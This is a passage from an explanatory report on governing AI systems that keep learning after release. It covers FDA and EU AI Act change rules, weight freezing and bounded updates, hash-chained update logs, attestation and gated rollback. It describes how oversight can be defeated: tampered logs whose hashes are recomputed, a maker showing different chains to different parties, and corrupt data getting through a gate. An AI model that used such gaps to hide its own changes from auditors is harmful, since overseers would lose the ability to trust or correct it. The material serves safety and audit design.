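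Congress gave this idea a legal basis in 2022. Under the resulting law, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without another submission. The agency issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, and states whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and on every device or only some.
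- **Modification protocol.** This covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set criteria and install the update.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

The guidance therefore allows a device to update itself, even differently for each patient, as long as the maker can verify and validate each planned change and the device keeps its intended use. For on-device learning, testing is the harder requirement to meet.

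Suppose a heart monitor retrains its last layer on its owner's recordings, and the plan allows an update only if the new model detects at least 90% of irregular rhythms. If the maker wants 95% confidence in that figure for one owner, the model has to detect 29 confirmed episodes without missing any, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Someone with one episode a month would take more than two years to have that many, and the device couldn't use the same recordings for training. The maker could test the model on stored recordings from other patients instead, but those are weaker evidence of how well it works for the person wearing the monitor.

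No public document appears to describe an authorised device whose neural network keeps changing its own weights in use. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices doesn't record whether a device learns after release, so it can't show whether any such device exists. An authorised change plan doesn't prove continual learning, because a maker can use one to release a series of frozen models, testing each one first.

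The law also protects against gradual drift across products. Many new devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. A maker therefore can't use later, less closely reviewed versions as the standard for its next product.

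### The EU AI Act: planned and unplanned changes

The EU's AI Act explicitly includes systems that may adapt after deployment in its definition of AI. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

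Article 15 concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a hiring system that learns only from the people it recommends gets no data showing that it wrongly rejected somebody. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible.

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

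How this works will depend on how precisely a provider has to describe a change. "The model will adapt to each user" would cover almost anything, whereas an inspector could check a system against "The last layer may change, provided that accuracy on these tests stays above 95%". The Act doesn't set a numerical limit on how far a system's weights or behaviour may change.

These provisions have not yet been tested in practice. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Civil aviation stays mostly outside the Act's direct requirements and under EASA's rules.

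### When a changed system needs new approval

The three regimes would treat the same learning device quite differently:

| Regime | Changes that the first approval can cover | What calls for a new review |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | None that the model learns in operation | Any retrained model, through the process for design changes |
| FDA | Changes in an authorised plan, made by its protocol | A significant change outside the plan |
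| EU AI Act | Changes that the provider determined and documented in advance | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose |

The FDA and the EU both focus mainly on the plan for changes rather than on the weights. This is reasonable, because nobody can inspect weights that don't exist yet, but it makes the approval only as good as the evidence that changes will stay within the plan. The FDA reviews that evidence before authorising the device, while under the AI Act often only the provider has assessed it before the system goes on sale.

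Neither approach handles unexpected side effects very well. The wristband was following its update rule exactly when it began to misread gravel rides. A plan that allowed such updates and set only a minimum overall accuracy would have permitted the change, because overall accuracy stayed the same. A plan that listed each activity separately would have caught it.

A regulator's acceptance shows that the maker met the criteria in force at the time, but it isn't direct evidence of safety. For systems that keep learning, there is hardly any service data to show whether those criteria are the right ones.

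### Proposals for models that learn from their users

General-purpose language models raise further legal problems, because a single model can have millions of users and no fixed purpose. Some laws, including parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that this threshold becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do if the model keeps gaining abilities in use. If each user's copy develops separately, there could be at least as many models to regulate as users.

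Some commentators would rather regulate the companies that build AI than individual models. Continual learning weakens that approach too, because it shifts some control over what a model becomes from the company to its users, even though the company still has the expertise.

In Wilf-Townsend's example, a laboratory builds a model that doesn't discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may have been unable to detect it. The laboratory could have detected it but may never have seen the agent's copy. The software company knew the industry's risks and may be best placed to prevent the harm, though it neither built the original model nor supplied the data that changed it.

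Under the AI Act, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. But the rule seems to have been written for deliberate changes, and it is unclear whether an agent "modifies" a system merely by using it.

Wilf-Townsend considers several responses without settling on one. Regulators could require continuous monitoring, examine individual copies, or restrict how developers let their models change. Monitoring each copy would raise the privacy problems described earlier, and making users liable might discourage them from adopting the technology. Goemans and colleagues also suggest monitoring after release, but add that much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

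A change in testing could also help. Developers are increasingly asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limits. For a model that keeps learning, such a test could include what a user might teach it in a month. The result would still be an estimate, but it would at least cover the model people will be using as well as the one that was released.

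All of these options are easier if the company hosts each user's copy on its own servers, where it can save and test the weights and withdraw an update. If the copy is on the user's own computer, a regulator would have to rely on limits built into the model before release, or on records the device keeps about itself.

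## Limiting change by freezing weights or bounding updates

A maker can decide before release how far a device's weights may move. The strictest choice is to freeze them all, and a less strict one is to freeze most of the network and let a small part learn. A maker can also let many weights move but keep them inside a fixed region. All of these limits reduce the device's ability to adapt, and some keep a stored file unchanged while still letting the device's behavior change.

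### Freezing everything

Freezing every weight keeps the audited model in use, at a cost that depends on what the device needs to learn.

A language model with frozen weights may lose little ability to answer questions about new facts, because it can look them up. Liu and colleagues tested this with 2,000 obscure facts, about 16% of which their models could already recall. They either trained the models on the facts or left the weights unchanged and used software to search a document store and add the results to the prompt. When the store held each fact as a separate sentence, the frozen models answered 97% to 99% of the questions, compared with 82% and 90% for two models trained on the facts. When each fact was inside a longer paragraph, as in an ordinary document store, the search often missed it. The best frozen result then fell to about 75%, while the trained models did as well as before.

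A vibration monitor can't look up how its pump will sound next month, but its maker could train several versions of the last layer, test each one, and have the monitor select the one that suits its mounting. Liu and colleagues report that Apple does something related with its language models, combining a frozen base with swappable sets of extra weights. A device that only switches between tested versions always runs an audited model, but it can't adapt to a mounting that none of the versions fits.

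### Freezing all but a small part

Letting only the last layer learn leaves most of the network unchanged, but it doesn't limit what the device can decide. Suppose the frozen layers of a pump monitor turn each recording into two features, x₁ and x₂, and the last layer raises an alarm if the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. The factory weights are (1.00, −1.00). A worn bearing produces the features (0.8, 0.3), which give a score of 0.50, so the alarm sounds.

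As in the earlier example, the bearing was already worn when the monitor began learning what is normal. Each update therefore teaches the last layer that the right answer is "no alarm". With the same update rule as the wristband and a learning rate of 0.5, three updates are enough:

| Updates | Last-layer weights | Score for the worn bearing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, −1.00) | 0.50 | Alarm |
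| 1 | (0.75, −1.09) | 0.27 | Alarm |
| 2 | (0.52, −1.18) | 0.07 | Alarm |
| 3 | (0.32, −1.26) | −0.12 | No alarm |

The frozen layers still produce (0.8, 0.3), and their hash matches the audited file. In the larger pump monitor described earlier, the last layer holds 650 of the 32,768 weights, so 98% of its weights could match the audited version while the device failed to detect any worn bearings.

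Partial freezing rules out some changes. The last layer can only recombine the features it receives, so it can't learn to separate two conditions if the frozen layers produce identical features for both. Repair is also easy, since restoring the last layer's 650 bytes brings back the original model.

Freezing more of a network tends to reduce both learning and side effects. Liu and colleagues measured this on a language model with 1.7 billion weights by allowing changes in only some of its matrices, using the bounded updates described below. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and it was about 29 before training:

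| Matrices that could change | Questions on new facts answered correctly | Perplexity on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| All 196 | 94.6% | 45.0 |
| 84 in the feed-forward layers | 90.0% | 36.4 |
| 112 in the attention layers | 79.8% | 32.0 |

When they trained only the normalisation weights, about 57,000 numbers, the model answered 1.8% of the questions, which is hardly better than before training.

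A developer might instead try to protect whatever part of the network matters most for safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning weakens safety as the weights drift in particular "danger directions", so the direction of a change matters as well as its size. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates which start at right angles to the sensitive directions don't stay that way as training continues, so checking an update once isn't enough. *PLATE* (2026) reports that an exact condition for zero forgetting requires the old data, which a small device may not have room to store. Approximate protection leaves some forgetting in the worst case.

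Another option is to pull every weight back towards its starting value. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use such a method, called anchored weight decay, while retraining a model to refuse harmful requests. Each step is

new θ = θ + αg − αλ(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is a weight, θ₀ its starting value, g the change that training favours, α the step size and λ the strength of the pull. If g stays constant, the weight settles at a distance of g/λ from its start. With g = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, that distance is 0.2, and doubling g doubles it. The pull therefore reduces drift but doesn't cap it. To limit changes in behaviour, even a firm cap would need the link between weights and behaviour discussed earlier. Latif and colleagues did not measure that link, and they don't present their bound as a safety certificate.

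### A region where a property is proved

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, supply this missing link for some networks. They start from a property that someone wants to keep, such as a maximum error rate on a task the model already performs. Let φ(θ, x, y) be the error of a model with weights θ on an input x with correct answer y. A region T around the released weights is safe if

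average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where δ is the highest acceptable average error. An update that ends inside T keeps the property no matter what data or training method produced it, so the guarantee would hold even if an attacker chose the data.

The released weights alone form a safe region, but a useless one, because they leave no room to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest safe region. Searching through every possible shape is impractical, so they use simple ones. A box gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. A zonotope can also have slanted sides, which lets it express a rule such as "this weight may rise if that one falls". They mention both but work out the method for boxes:

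1. Put a small interval around each trained weight.
2. For each test example, calculate the lowest and highest value that every unit could have with any weights in the box, one layer at a time. This is called interval bound propagation, and it takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.
3. Assume the worst for each example by combining the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible scores for all the others.
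4. Widen the intervals, with a penalty that grows whenever the worst-case average error exceeds δ.
5. Check the finished box using the real error rate, because the search relies on a smoother substitute.

Applying the box is much simpler. After each update, any weight that has passed a limit moves back to that limit, a step called projection.

The wristband's two weights show how this works. The factory values are (2.00, −1.00), and the maker wants three results to stay correct: the ordinary walk, cycling on a smooth road and cycling on gravel. All the motion readings are positive, so the two cycling scores are highest when both weights are at their upper limits. For gravel, with a reading of (0.3, 1.0), that highest score must stay below zero:

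0.3 × (upper limit of w₁) + (upper limit of w₂) < 0

The walk needs the opposite check, with both weights at their lower limits. Both of these boxes pass all three checks. The owner's correction for the pushchair walk proposes the weights (2.16, −0.53), which lie outside both:

| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for w₁ | 1.00 to 2.20 | 1.00 to 3.00 |
| Limits for w₂ | −1.50 to −0.67 | −1.50 to −0.91 |
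| Area | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Highest possible score for gravel | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Weights after projection | (2.16, −0.67) | (2.16, −0.91) |
| Probability that the pushchair walk is a walk | 0.52 | 0.43 |

With Box A, the wristband learns the correction and still recognises the gravel ride. Box B is larger but blocks the correction, because its extra room is in a direction the owner doesn't need. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments. Their search kept finding larger boxes, but the ones that left the most room for the next task appeared early, so they save several boxes during the search. A zonotope could do better here, since the true boundary for gravel is a slanted line that a box can touch only at a corner.

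### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the specified property. Suppose the owner later cycles over cobbles, producing a reading of (0.35, 1.0). The factory weights give a 43% probability of walking, so the wristband correctly logs a bicycle ride. After the correction in Box A, the probability is 52% and the wristband wrongly logs a walk. The proof still holds because the property didn't include cycling over cobbles.

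A model can also meet an average requirement despite a serious failure. If the property requires 95% accuracy on 1,000 recordings and only 20 come from worn bearings, a pump monitor could miss all 20 and still satisfy it. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which can stay within a limit on average safety loss while behaving worse on a substantial share of the safety prompts. A separate requirement for each important condition would help, but it would also shrink the box.

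The proof also concerns only data like the maker's, so it is weaker evidence about a pump with an unusual mounting.

A small test set also requires a safety margin. For an error rate between 0 and 1, N independent examples and 95% confidence, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' formula gives

margin = √(ln(20) / 2N)

With 1,000 examples, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the measured worst-case error rate must be 6.1% or less to certify a rate of at most 10%. With the pump monitor's 200 recordings, the margin is 8.7 points. The maker should keep these examples separate from those used to choose the box, because the box may otherwise fit them unusually well.

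### How much learning the box allows

On standard tests, the boxes often allowed about as much learning as methods without guarantees. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits into five pairs and trained a small network on one pair after another. In the hardest version, the network had to recognise every digit seen so far without being told which pair it came from. Average accuracy was competitive with that of the established methods, though all the methods got worse as the number of digits grew.

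The loss of learning ability is clearer in a separate experiment on learning just the second pair. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the new digits was only 20%. The researchers then used a small sample of the future digits to decide which weights needed room to change, froze 82.5% of the weights, and reached 73%. Without that sample, the best result was 39%. A maker who can predict roughly what a device will need to learn can therefore design a much more useful box, but unexpected conditions are harder to allow for.

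Other tests used larger models but updated much smaller parts of them. For photographs, the researchers trained a whole network on the first task and then changed only its last layer. For hate speech and product-style sentiment labels in several languages, they trained a simple classifier on the outputs of frozen language models. The classifiers kept a useful guaranteed minimum performance on the original task and sometimes matched a method without a guarantee on the new one. These results don't show that anyone can prove the same kind of guarantee for a chatbot whose own weights change.

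Depth is the main obstacle because interval bound propagation treats the units in each layer as if they could all reach their worst values independently, and the resulting errors accumulate through the layers. For example, if a unit's value lies between 1 and 3, subtracting the value from itself always gives 0, but interval arithmetic that treats the two copies as independent gives a range from −2 to 2. To keep the worst case acceptable, the method has to give the early layers tiny intervals, which may leave them effectively frozen.

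To avoid this, *InTAct* (2025) limits the network's internal signals instead of its weights. It records the range of signals at each layer and trains the layer to keep its response unchanged within that range. This gives a guarantee for each layer without relying on the loose bounds for the whole network, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs whose signals fall outside the recorded ranges.

A box suits a small device better than its training time would suggest. In a two-task test, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training, and 13 of the 43 seconds were spent finding the box. A maker can find the box once, at the factory. The pump monitor would then need to store two limits for each of its 650 trainable weights, or 1,300 bytes, and compare each weight with its limits after an update. The bounds on each score would also be exact, because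 the frozen layers always produce the same features for a given test recording.

Protecting newly learned tasks as well is harder, because the device has to compute a box for each task and keep its weights where all the boxes overlap. That overlap shrinks with each new task.

### Keeping the released file

Liu and colleagues' in-cell learning also confines each weight to an interval, but for a different purpose. Developers often release language models in a compressed 4-bit form, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes, along with a scale shared by a block of weights. Each code stands for a single value, and the compression software rounds every weight in the surrounding interval to it. In-cell learning uses the space inside that interval:

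W = Ŵ + M × tanh(s × BAᵀ)

Ŵ is the matrix of stored values. M contains the distance from each stored value to the nearer end of its interval, minus a margin of 1% of the interval's width. A and B are small matrices that training adjusts, and s is a fixed number that sets how sharply the weights respond. Because the output of tanh is always between −1 and 1, and the multiplication by M applies to each weight separately, training cannot move any weight outside its interval.

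For example, suppose a code stands for 0.20 and its neighbours stand for 0.10 and 0.30. Every value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, and M is 0.049. If training sets the value inside the tanh to 0.8, the weight becomes 0.20 + 0.049 × 0.66, or about 0.232, which still rounds to 0.20. If training sets it to 10, the weight is just under 0.249. An ordinary update that added 0.08 would give 0.28, which rounds to 0.30 and changes the file.

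The small update is kept in a separate file, and deleting that file restores the released model exactly. Until then, the device computes with the value 0.232, so the model in use differs from the released one.

These small changes can store a surprising amount of information. Liu and colleagues trained models on 291 recent facts, including drug approvals, lottery draws and rocket launches, and asked 507 questions about them. They report that nine compressed models, with roughly 2 to 32 billion weights, answered 83% to 99% of the questions correctly. The six models they tested before training had answered fewer than 2% correctly.

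Limited storage precision can break the guarantee. In one test on a model with 8 billion weights, 37,443 weights crossed into a neighbouring interval because the storage format couldn't represent such small changes accurately. Freezing the 272,192 weights in the affected blocks prevented this and left the model with almost as much room to learn.

### The same file, different behaviour

The clearest evidence that preserving a file doesn't preserve behaviour comes from a longer test. Liu and colleagues taught the 8-billion-weight model six sets of 500 facts in turn, with rehearsal of earlier sets. These are its scores on four general tests, in per cent:

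| Test | Released model | After the first set | After the sixth set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 78.7 | 78.5 | 74.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 55.8 | 56.3 | 52.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 68.8 | 70.0 | 64.2 |
| HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning) | 67.7 | 59.5 | 54.0 |

HellaSwag fell by 13.7 points over the full cycle. The other scores fell by 3 to 5 points, but these drops are less certain because each score had a standard error of about 2 points. Most of the HellaSwag loss had already appeared after the first set, when the released file was still intact.

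A matched run without the intervals did about the same damage, losing 14.5 points on HellaSwag. It learned slightly more, but 29% of its weights ended up outside the intervals. So the intervals preserved the file and reduced learning only slightly, but they did little to protect the model's behaviour.

In a more extreme case, the researchers used a different procedure, training a model without limits and then forcing its weights back into their intervals. Training had already gone badly wrong, and the resulting model had a perplexity in the millions, compared with about 9 for the released model. It answered none of the questions about the new facts, yet every weight rounded to the correct code. The box in *Provably Safe Model Updates* would have prevented a failure of the property it protects, because its limits come from a calculation about the model's answers, whereas those in in-cell learning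 come from the compression format.

This is why Liu and colleagues don't claim that the original validation carries over to the updated model. They recommend rerunning the behavioural tests on the weights in use. A matching file also can't show whether the new facts are true, because an update containing false ones would pass the same check. An auditor who compares files has to include the scales as well as the codes, because changing a scale changes the model's weights without changing any of the codes.

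An operator gains a fixed reference that makes later changes easier to identify and undo. This could be useful when many devices share one released model, as long as someone tests each update.

The file can't stay fixed forever if the model has to keep learning. Each new set of facts uses up some of the room left for the weights to change, and the model can gradually lose its ability to learn while the file still passes every check. In the six-set test, the researchers rounded the updated weights to new codes after the second and fourth sets. This restored much of the room, but each time it changed about a third of the codes and produced a new file to audit. Even with this rounding, the share of facts the model learned from each new set fell from 76% for the first to 38% for the sixth.

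In-cell learning is also far beyond what a microcontroller could do alone. The six-set cycle took 7.3 hours on a powerful graphics card, and people chose the facts, the rehearsal material and the time of each update. For a pump monitor, a frozen extractor and a box around the last layer are more realistic. The monitor could also report how many weights have reached their limits, which would fit in one radio message. If the count was high, the maker would know that this pump required more change than the approved box allows, though that wouldn't prove the monitor was unsafe.

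## Recording change with logs, signatures and rollback

Freezing and bounding limit the values a device's weights can take, but they don't record how the weights changed. After a fault, an investigator has to work out which update caused it and which earlier version to restore.

After the pushchair correction, the wristband's weights were (2.16, −0.53), and it misread gravel rides as walks. Suppose the owner notices a week later and relabels a gravel ride as cycling. The same update rule moves the weights to (2.08, −0.80). The wristband now classifies gravel rides correctly, but it gives a pushchair walk only a 46% probability of being a walk, so it again logs the walk as a bicycle ride. The owner complains that the earlier correction has been lost, and nobody can tell why from the current weights alone.

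### What an update record has to hold

To answer the complaint, the maker needs an entry for each update. For the gravel correction it might look like this:

| Part of the entry | The gravel correction | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the previous weights | Hash of (2.16, −0.53) | Which version the device updated |
| The change, or the data behind it | Reading (0.3, 1.0), label "cycling" | What prompted the update |
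| Learning settings | Version of the update rule, learning rate 0.5 | How to recompute the result |
| Time | 9 June, 18:40 | Which events came before and after |
| Test results | Gravel ride now right, pushchair walk now wrong | What the update improved and what it damaged |
| Authority | Owner's correction, allowed by the maker's policy | Who or what approved the change |

Here the test results show that the gravel correction undid the pushchair one. The change in the weights is enough to rebuild a version, but explaining that change usually requires the data.

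Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a smaller record for self-updating models in regulated businesses. It holds a hash, a time and a measure of how far the model's answers have moved on a fixed set of reference inputs:

δ = Σ p_old ln(p_old / p_new)

The sum covers every reference input and every possible answer. On the wristband's four activities, δ is 0.14 for the pushchair correction and 0.04 for the gravel correction. To save space, the device would send a record only when the running total since the last record passes a threshold, so it would send nothing while the model isn't changing.

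The running total measures activity, and Nagaraj warns against treating it as the distance from the audited model. The wristband's total is 0.18, but its current answers differ from the factory model's by only 0.03, because the gravel correction partly reversed the pushchair one. Sparse records are better for monitoring than for investigation, because nobody can later reconstruct the unreported updates if the device discards the data behind them.

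*MMLA* (2026), an untested design for learning systems, would keep separate records of how each update happened, whether it helped and what harm it did. A good result in one record could not make up for a gap in another. This seems sensible, since people are least likely to question an update that raises accuracy.

### A three-entry hash chain

Anyone who can edit a log can hide an update. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including each entry's hash in the next entry. Nagaraj's version is

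h_t = Hash(W_t, h_{t−1}, Hash(B_t))

where W_t is the set of weights after update t and B_t is the data behind the update. The technique predates modern machine learning. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

A toy hash makes the steps easy to follow. Write the weights in hundredths, and turn each reading and label into one number d by dropping the decimal points. The pushchair reading (0.5, 1.5) with label 1 becomes 5151, and the gravel reading (0.3, 1.0) with label 0 becomes 3100. The toy hash is the last three digits of

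7w₁ + 11w₂ + 13d + 17 × (previous hash)

| Entry | w₁, w₂ | d | Previous hash | Sum | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory release | 200, −100 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Pushchair correction | 216, −53 | 5151 | 300 | 72,992 | 992 |
| Gravel correction | 208, −80 | 3100 | 992 | 57,740 | 740 |

Suppose the wristband sends the final hash, 740, to its maker, and someone then alters the log. Recomputing the chain gives a different final hash each time:

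| Alteration | Final hash |
|---|---|
| Change the vibration weight in the pushchair entry from −0.53 to −0.60 | 431 |
| Delete the pushchair entry | 976 |
| Swap the two corrections | 484 |
| Cut off the gravel entry | 992 |

The maker can detect all four, but only because it holds the number 740. If it had last heard from the wristband before the gravel correction, it would hold 992 and would accept the shortened log as genuine. Someone who controls the wristband can also change an entry and recompute every later hash. The chain therefore protects entries only up to the latest hash that somebody else has stored. (The toy hash has just 1,000 possible values, so forging a match is easy. A real one such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷.)

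A maker that runs the log could show one chain to a regulator and another to its customers. To guard against this, *NovaFabric* has independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

### Running the updates again

An intact chain shows that nobody has edited the log since the outside copy was made, but the recorded data may not be what produced the recorded weights. An investigator can check this by starting from the audited weights, replaying each recorded update in order and comparing the result with the logged hash.

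Replay requires the training data itself, since a hash can't be used for training, and any random seeds, the starting numbers from which software generates choices such as the order of training examples. The arithmetic must also match exactly. The wristband reached a vibration weight of −0.80 by keeping full precision between updates. An investigator who starts the gravel correction from the rounded weights (2.16, −0.53) gets −0.79. The difference is harmless, but the hashes no longer match, and the mismatch looks the same as tampering. The order of additions matters too. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run.

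Exact replay is possible on conventional processors if developers plan for it. Xie (2026) reports in *SoftModel* that reruns from the same seed reproduced results bit for bit on ordinary CPUs. On a digital chip whose learning is deterministic, a failed replay shows that something other than the logged learning changed the weights, but not whether the cause was a stray particle or an attacker.

An investigator cannot exactly replay updates on analogue hardware such as memristor arrays, because no seed controls the physical noise in each update. The device can still log the weights it measures after each update, so the investigator can check whether they are plausible.

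### Signing the starting point

To sign a file, its publisher hashes it and processes the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a standard format for signing AI models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The *model-signing 1.1.1* software first checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes of the model's files and compares them with the signed ones, according to its package description.

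Secure boot applies the same idea when a device starts. A small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the check passes.

Both methods stop working for the weights after the first update, because the new hash doesn't match the signed one. A wristband with strict secure boot would be unable to load anything it had learned. The maker could leave the learned weights out of the check, but then the signature would cover only the software and the frozen layers. Putting the maker's private key on every wristband would be worse, since anyone who extracted the key could sign any model.

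The wristband therefore needs its own key and has to sign a different claim: that it started from the audited weights, ran the approved learning program on certain inputs and ended with weights that have a particular hash. A protected part of the chip has to produce this attestation so that the wristband's ordinary software can't forge it. The attestation should also include a fresh random number from the maker so that the wristband can't resend an old one. An internet draft by Sharif proposes a related step for AI models in general, tying signing keys to specific deployed copies.

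### Attested training on a microcontroller

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, built a system called SLAPP that attests to training on a real microcontroller. The chip runs at 110 megahertz with 256 kilobytes of RAM. Its TrustZone feature separates a small secure area, which holds the key, from the ordinary software. In one test, an electricity meter learned to forecast a household's demand:

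1. The meter empties its training data at the maker's request and proves that it has done so.
2. Each time it takes a reading, the secure area stores a hash of the growing dataset.
3. Before training, the secure area checks that the dataset still matches this hash.
4. After training, it seals a report that covers the program, the maker's request and the new weights.

The readings never leave the meter. SLAPP detected simulated attacks on both the stored readings and the trained weights.

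Training on 120 hourly readings took about 3.1 seconds, and preparing the evidence added roughly 0.65 seconds, nearly all of it spent hashing the program memory. When training took about 23 seconds, preparing the evidence still added around 0.6 seconds, or 2.6%. Because this extra time hardly depends on how long training takes, a wristband that attested to every correction would spend far longer attesting than learning, but it could attest to a day's updates together.

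SLAPP was built for federated learning, so the maker sends the starting weights for each round. A device that continues from its own weights would also have to protect them between updates. SLAPP can protect saved data between updates, but in the experiments it protected only the training data. Its standard design also blocks interruptions during training, which would be a problem for a controller that has to react to a sensor. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes describe a way to relax this restriction.

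Larger devices can record more. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, tracked the order of training steps and the use of important variables on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer with far more memory than a microcontroller. Training took 8.7% to 20% longer. The reports ranged from about 2 to 119 kilobytes. The largest was nearly four times the size of the pump monitor's entire set of weights, which took 50 hours to send by slow radio.

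The relative overhead can be small on servers. *Atlas* (2025) cites a figure below 10% for fine-tuning language models such as Llama 2 inside protected areas of Intel processors.

### Proofs that don't rely on trusted hardware

Attestation fails if someone breaks into the secure area or extracts its key. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this weakness by letting one party prove mathematically that it performed a computation correctly, without revealing the private data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof can cover every step of an update and tie it to particular data and weights.

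Producing these proofs takes a lot of time and memory, even when checking them is quick. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one training step for a small add-on to a language model took 16.8 seconds and 23.6 gigabytes of memory, about 90,000 times the RAM of SLAPP's microcontroller. A laptop could check the proof in 7.6 milliseconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion weights, but its figures are sums of timings for individual operations on a data-centre graphics processor rather than measurements of complete training runs.

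Verification can also take much longer than training. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), training a simple digit classifier took under 20 seconds, while verification took hours. For now, these proofs are more useful for retraining on a company's own servers than on a wristband.

### Updates that have to pass a test

A log records an update after it has happened, but a gated design also tests the update before the device adopts it. The device trains a working copy of the model while a committed copy keeps serving the user, and the working copy replaces the committed one only if it passes the test.

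In Xie's SoftModel, small networks can grow new units as well as change their weights, and no weights are ever permanently frozen. A gate compares the working copy with the serving copy on recent labelled examples that neither has trained on. The working copy must score strictly higher to pass. The system records each decision and keeps the earlier versions.

If the gate counted correct answers on the wristband's four activities, it would reject the pushchair correction, because the score is three out of four before and after. If the test set included a second pushchair walk, the correction would raise the score from three out of five to four out of five. The gate would then accept it, and the wristband would start misreading gravel rides. Which of the owner's activities the gate protects therefore depends on the choice of test examples.

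In Xie's experiments, the gate rejected every candidate in ten runs where the system offered it only untrained copies. The gate also left room for learning. Over a sequence of 40 image tasks, a small fixed network became worse at learning new tasks, and its accuracy after the first pass through the data fell by 4.9 to 10.8 percentage points. SoftModel's results ranged from a 5.0-point loss to a 2.6-point gain, and it declined less than the fixed network in all ten runs. But its accuracy was modest, averaging 58% on a sequence of digit tasks, compared with 75% for a network that had the maximum size from the start.

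Other experiments show how a gate can fail. When the data weren't changing, an early version of the gate approved eight network expansions, and all eight proved regrettable. In another case, a change passed its test, but the score later fell from 0.57 to 0.37. Xie eventually had candidates train alongside the serving model, promoted them only after they outperformed it, and allowed a period for reversing the decision. This avoided regretted changes in four of five runs, but it also delays useful updates, which would matter for a device that must adapt quickly.

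Xie assumes the operator is honest but may be careless. The same person can supply both the training data and the test examples, so someone who corrupts both can get a bad model through the gate. Xie suggests taking the test examples from a separate party. Even with honest examples, passing a check shows only that an update meets the requirements in that check, as Chen and colleagues point out. None of SoftModel's benchmarks measured refusals or other safety behaviour.

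A small device could use a simple version of this design. The pump monitor's trainable layer has only 650 weights, so a second copy takes little memory. Fresh labelled recordings for the gate would be much harder to get.

### Registries and rollback

A version registry lists each set of weights with its hash, the version it came from, its test results and whether it is in use. Rollback returns the device to an earlier version on that list and, in its simplest form, discards everything learned since.

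Suppose the maker discovers that a faulty sensor produced the pushchair reading and wants to remove that correction but keep the gravel one. There are three obvious ways to try:

| Method | Resulting weights | What happens to the gravel correction |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the factory version | (2.00, −1.00) | Lost |
| Subtract the pushchair change from the current weights | (1.92, −1.26) | Kept, but at the wrong size |
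| Replay the log without the pushchair correction | (1.94, −1.20) | Kept and recalculated |

Subtraction and replay give different weights because the size of the gravel correction depended on the weights produced by the pushchair correction. Only replay gives the model that would have resulted from the remaining data, so the maker needs to have kept that data. Even the replayed history is artificial, because the factory model already classified gravel rides correctly and the owner would have had nothing to correct without the pushchair correction.

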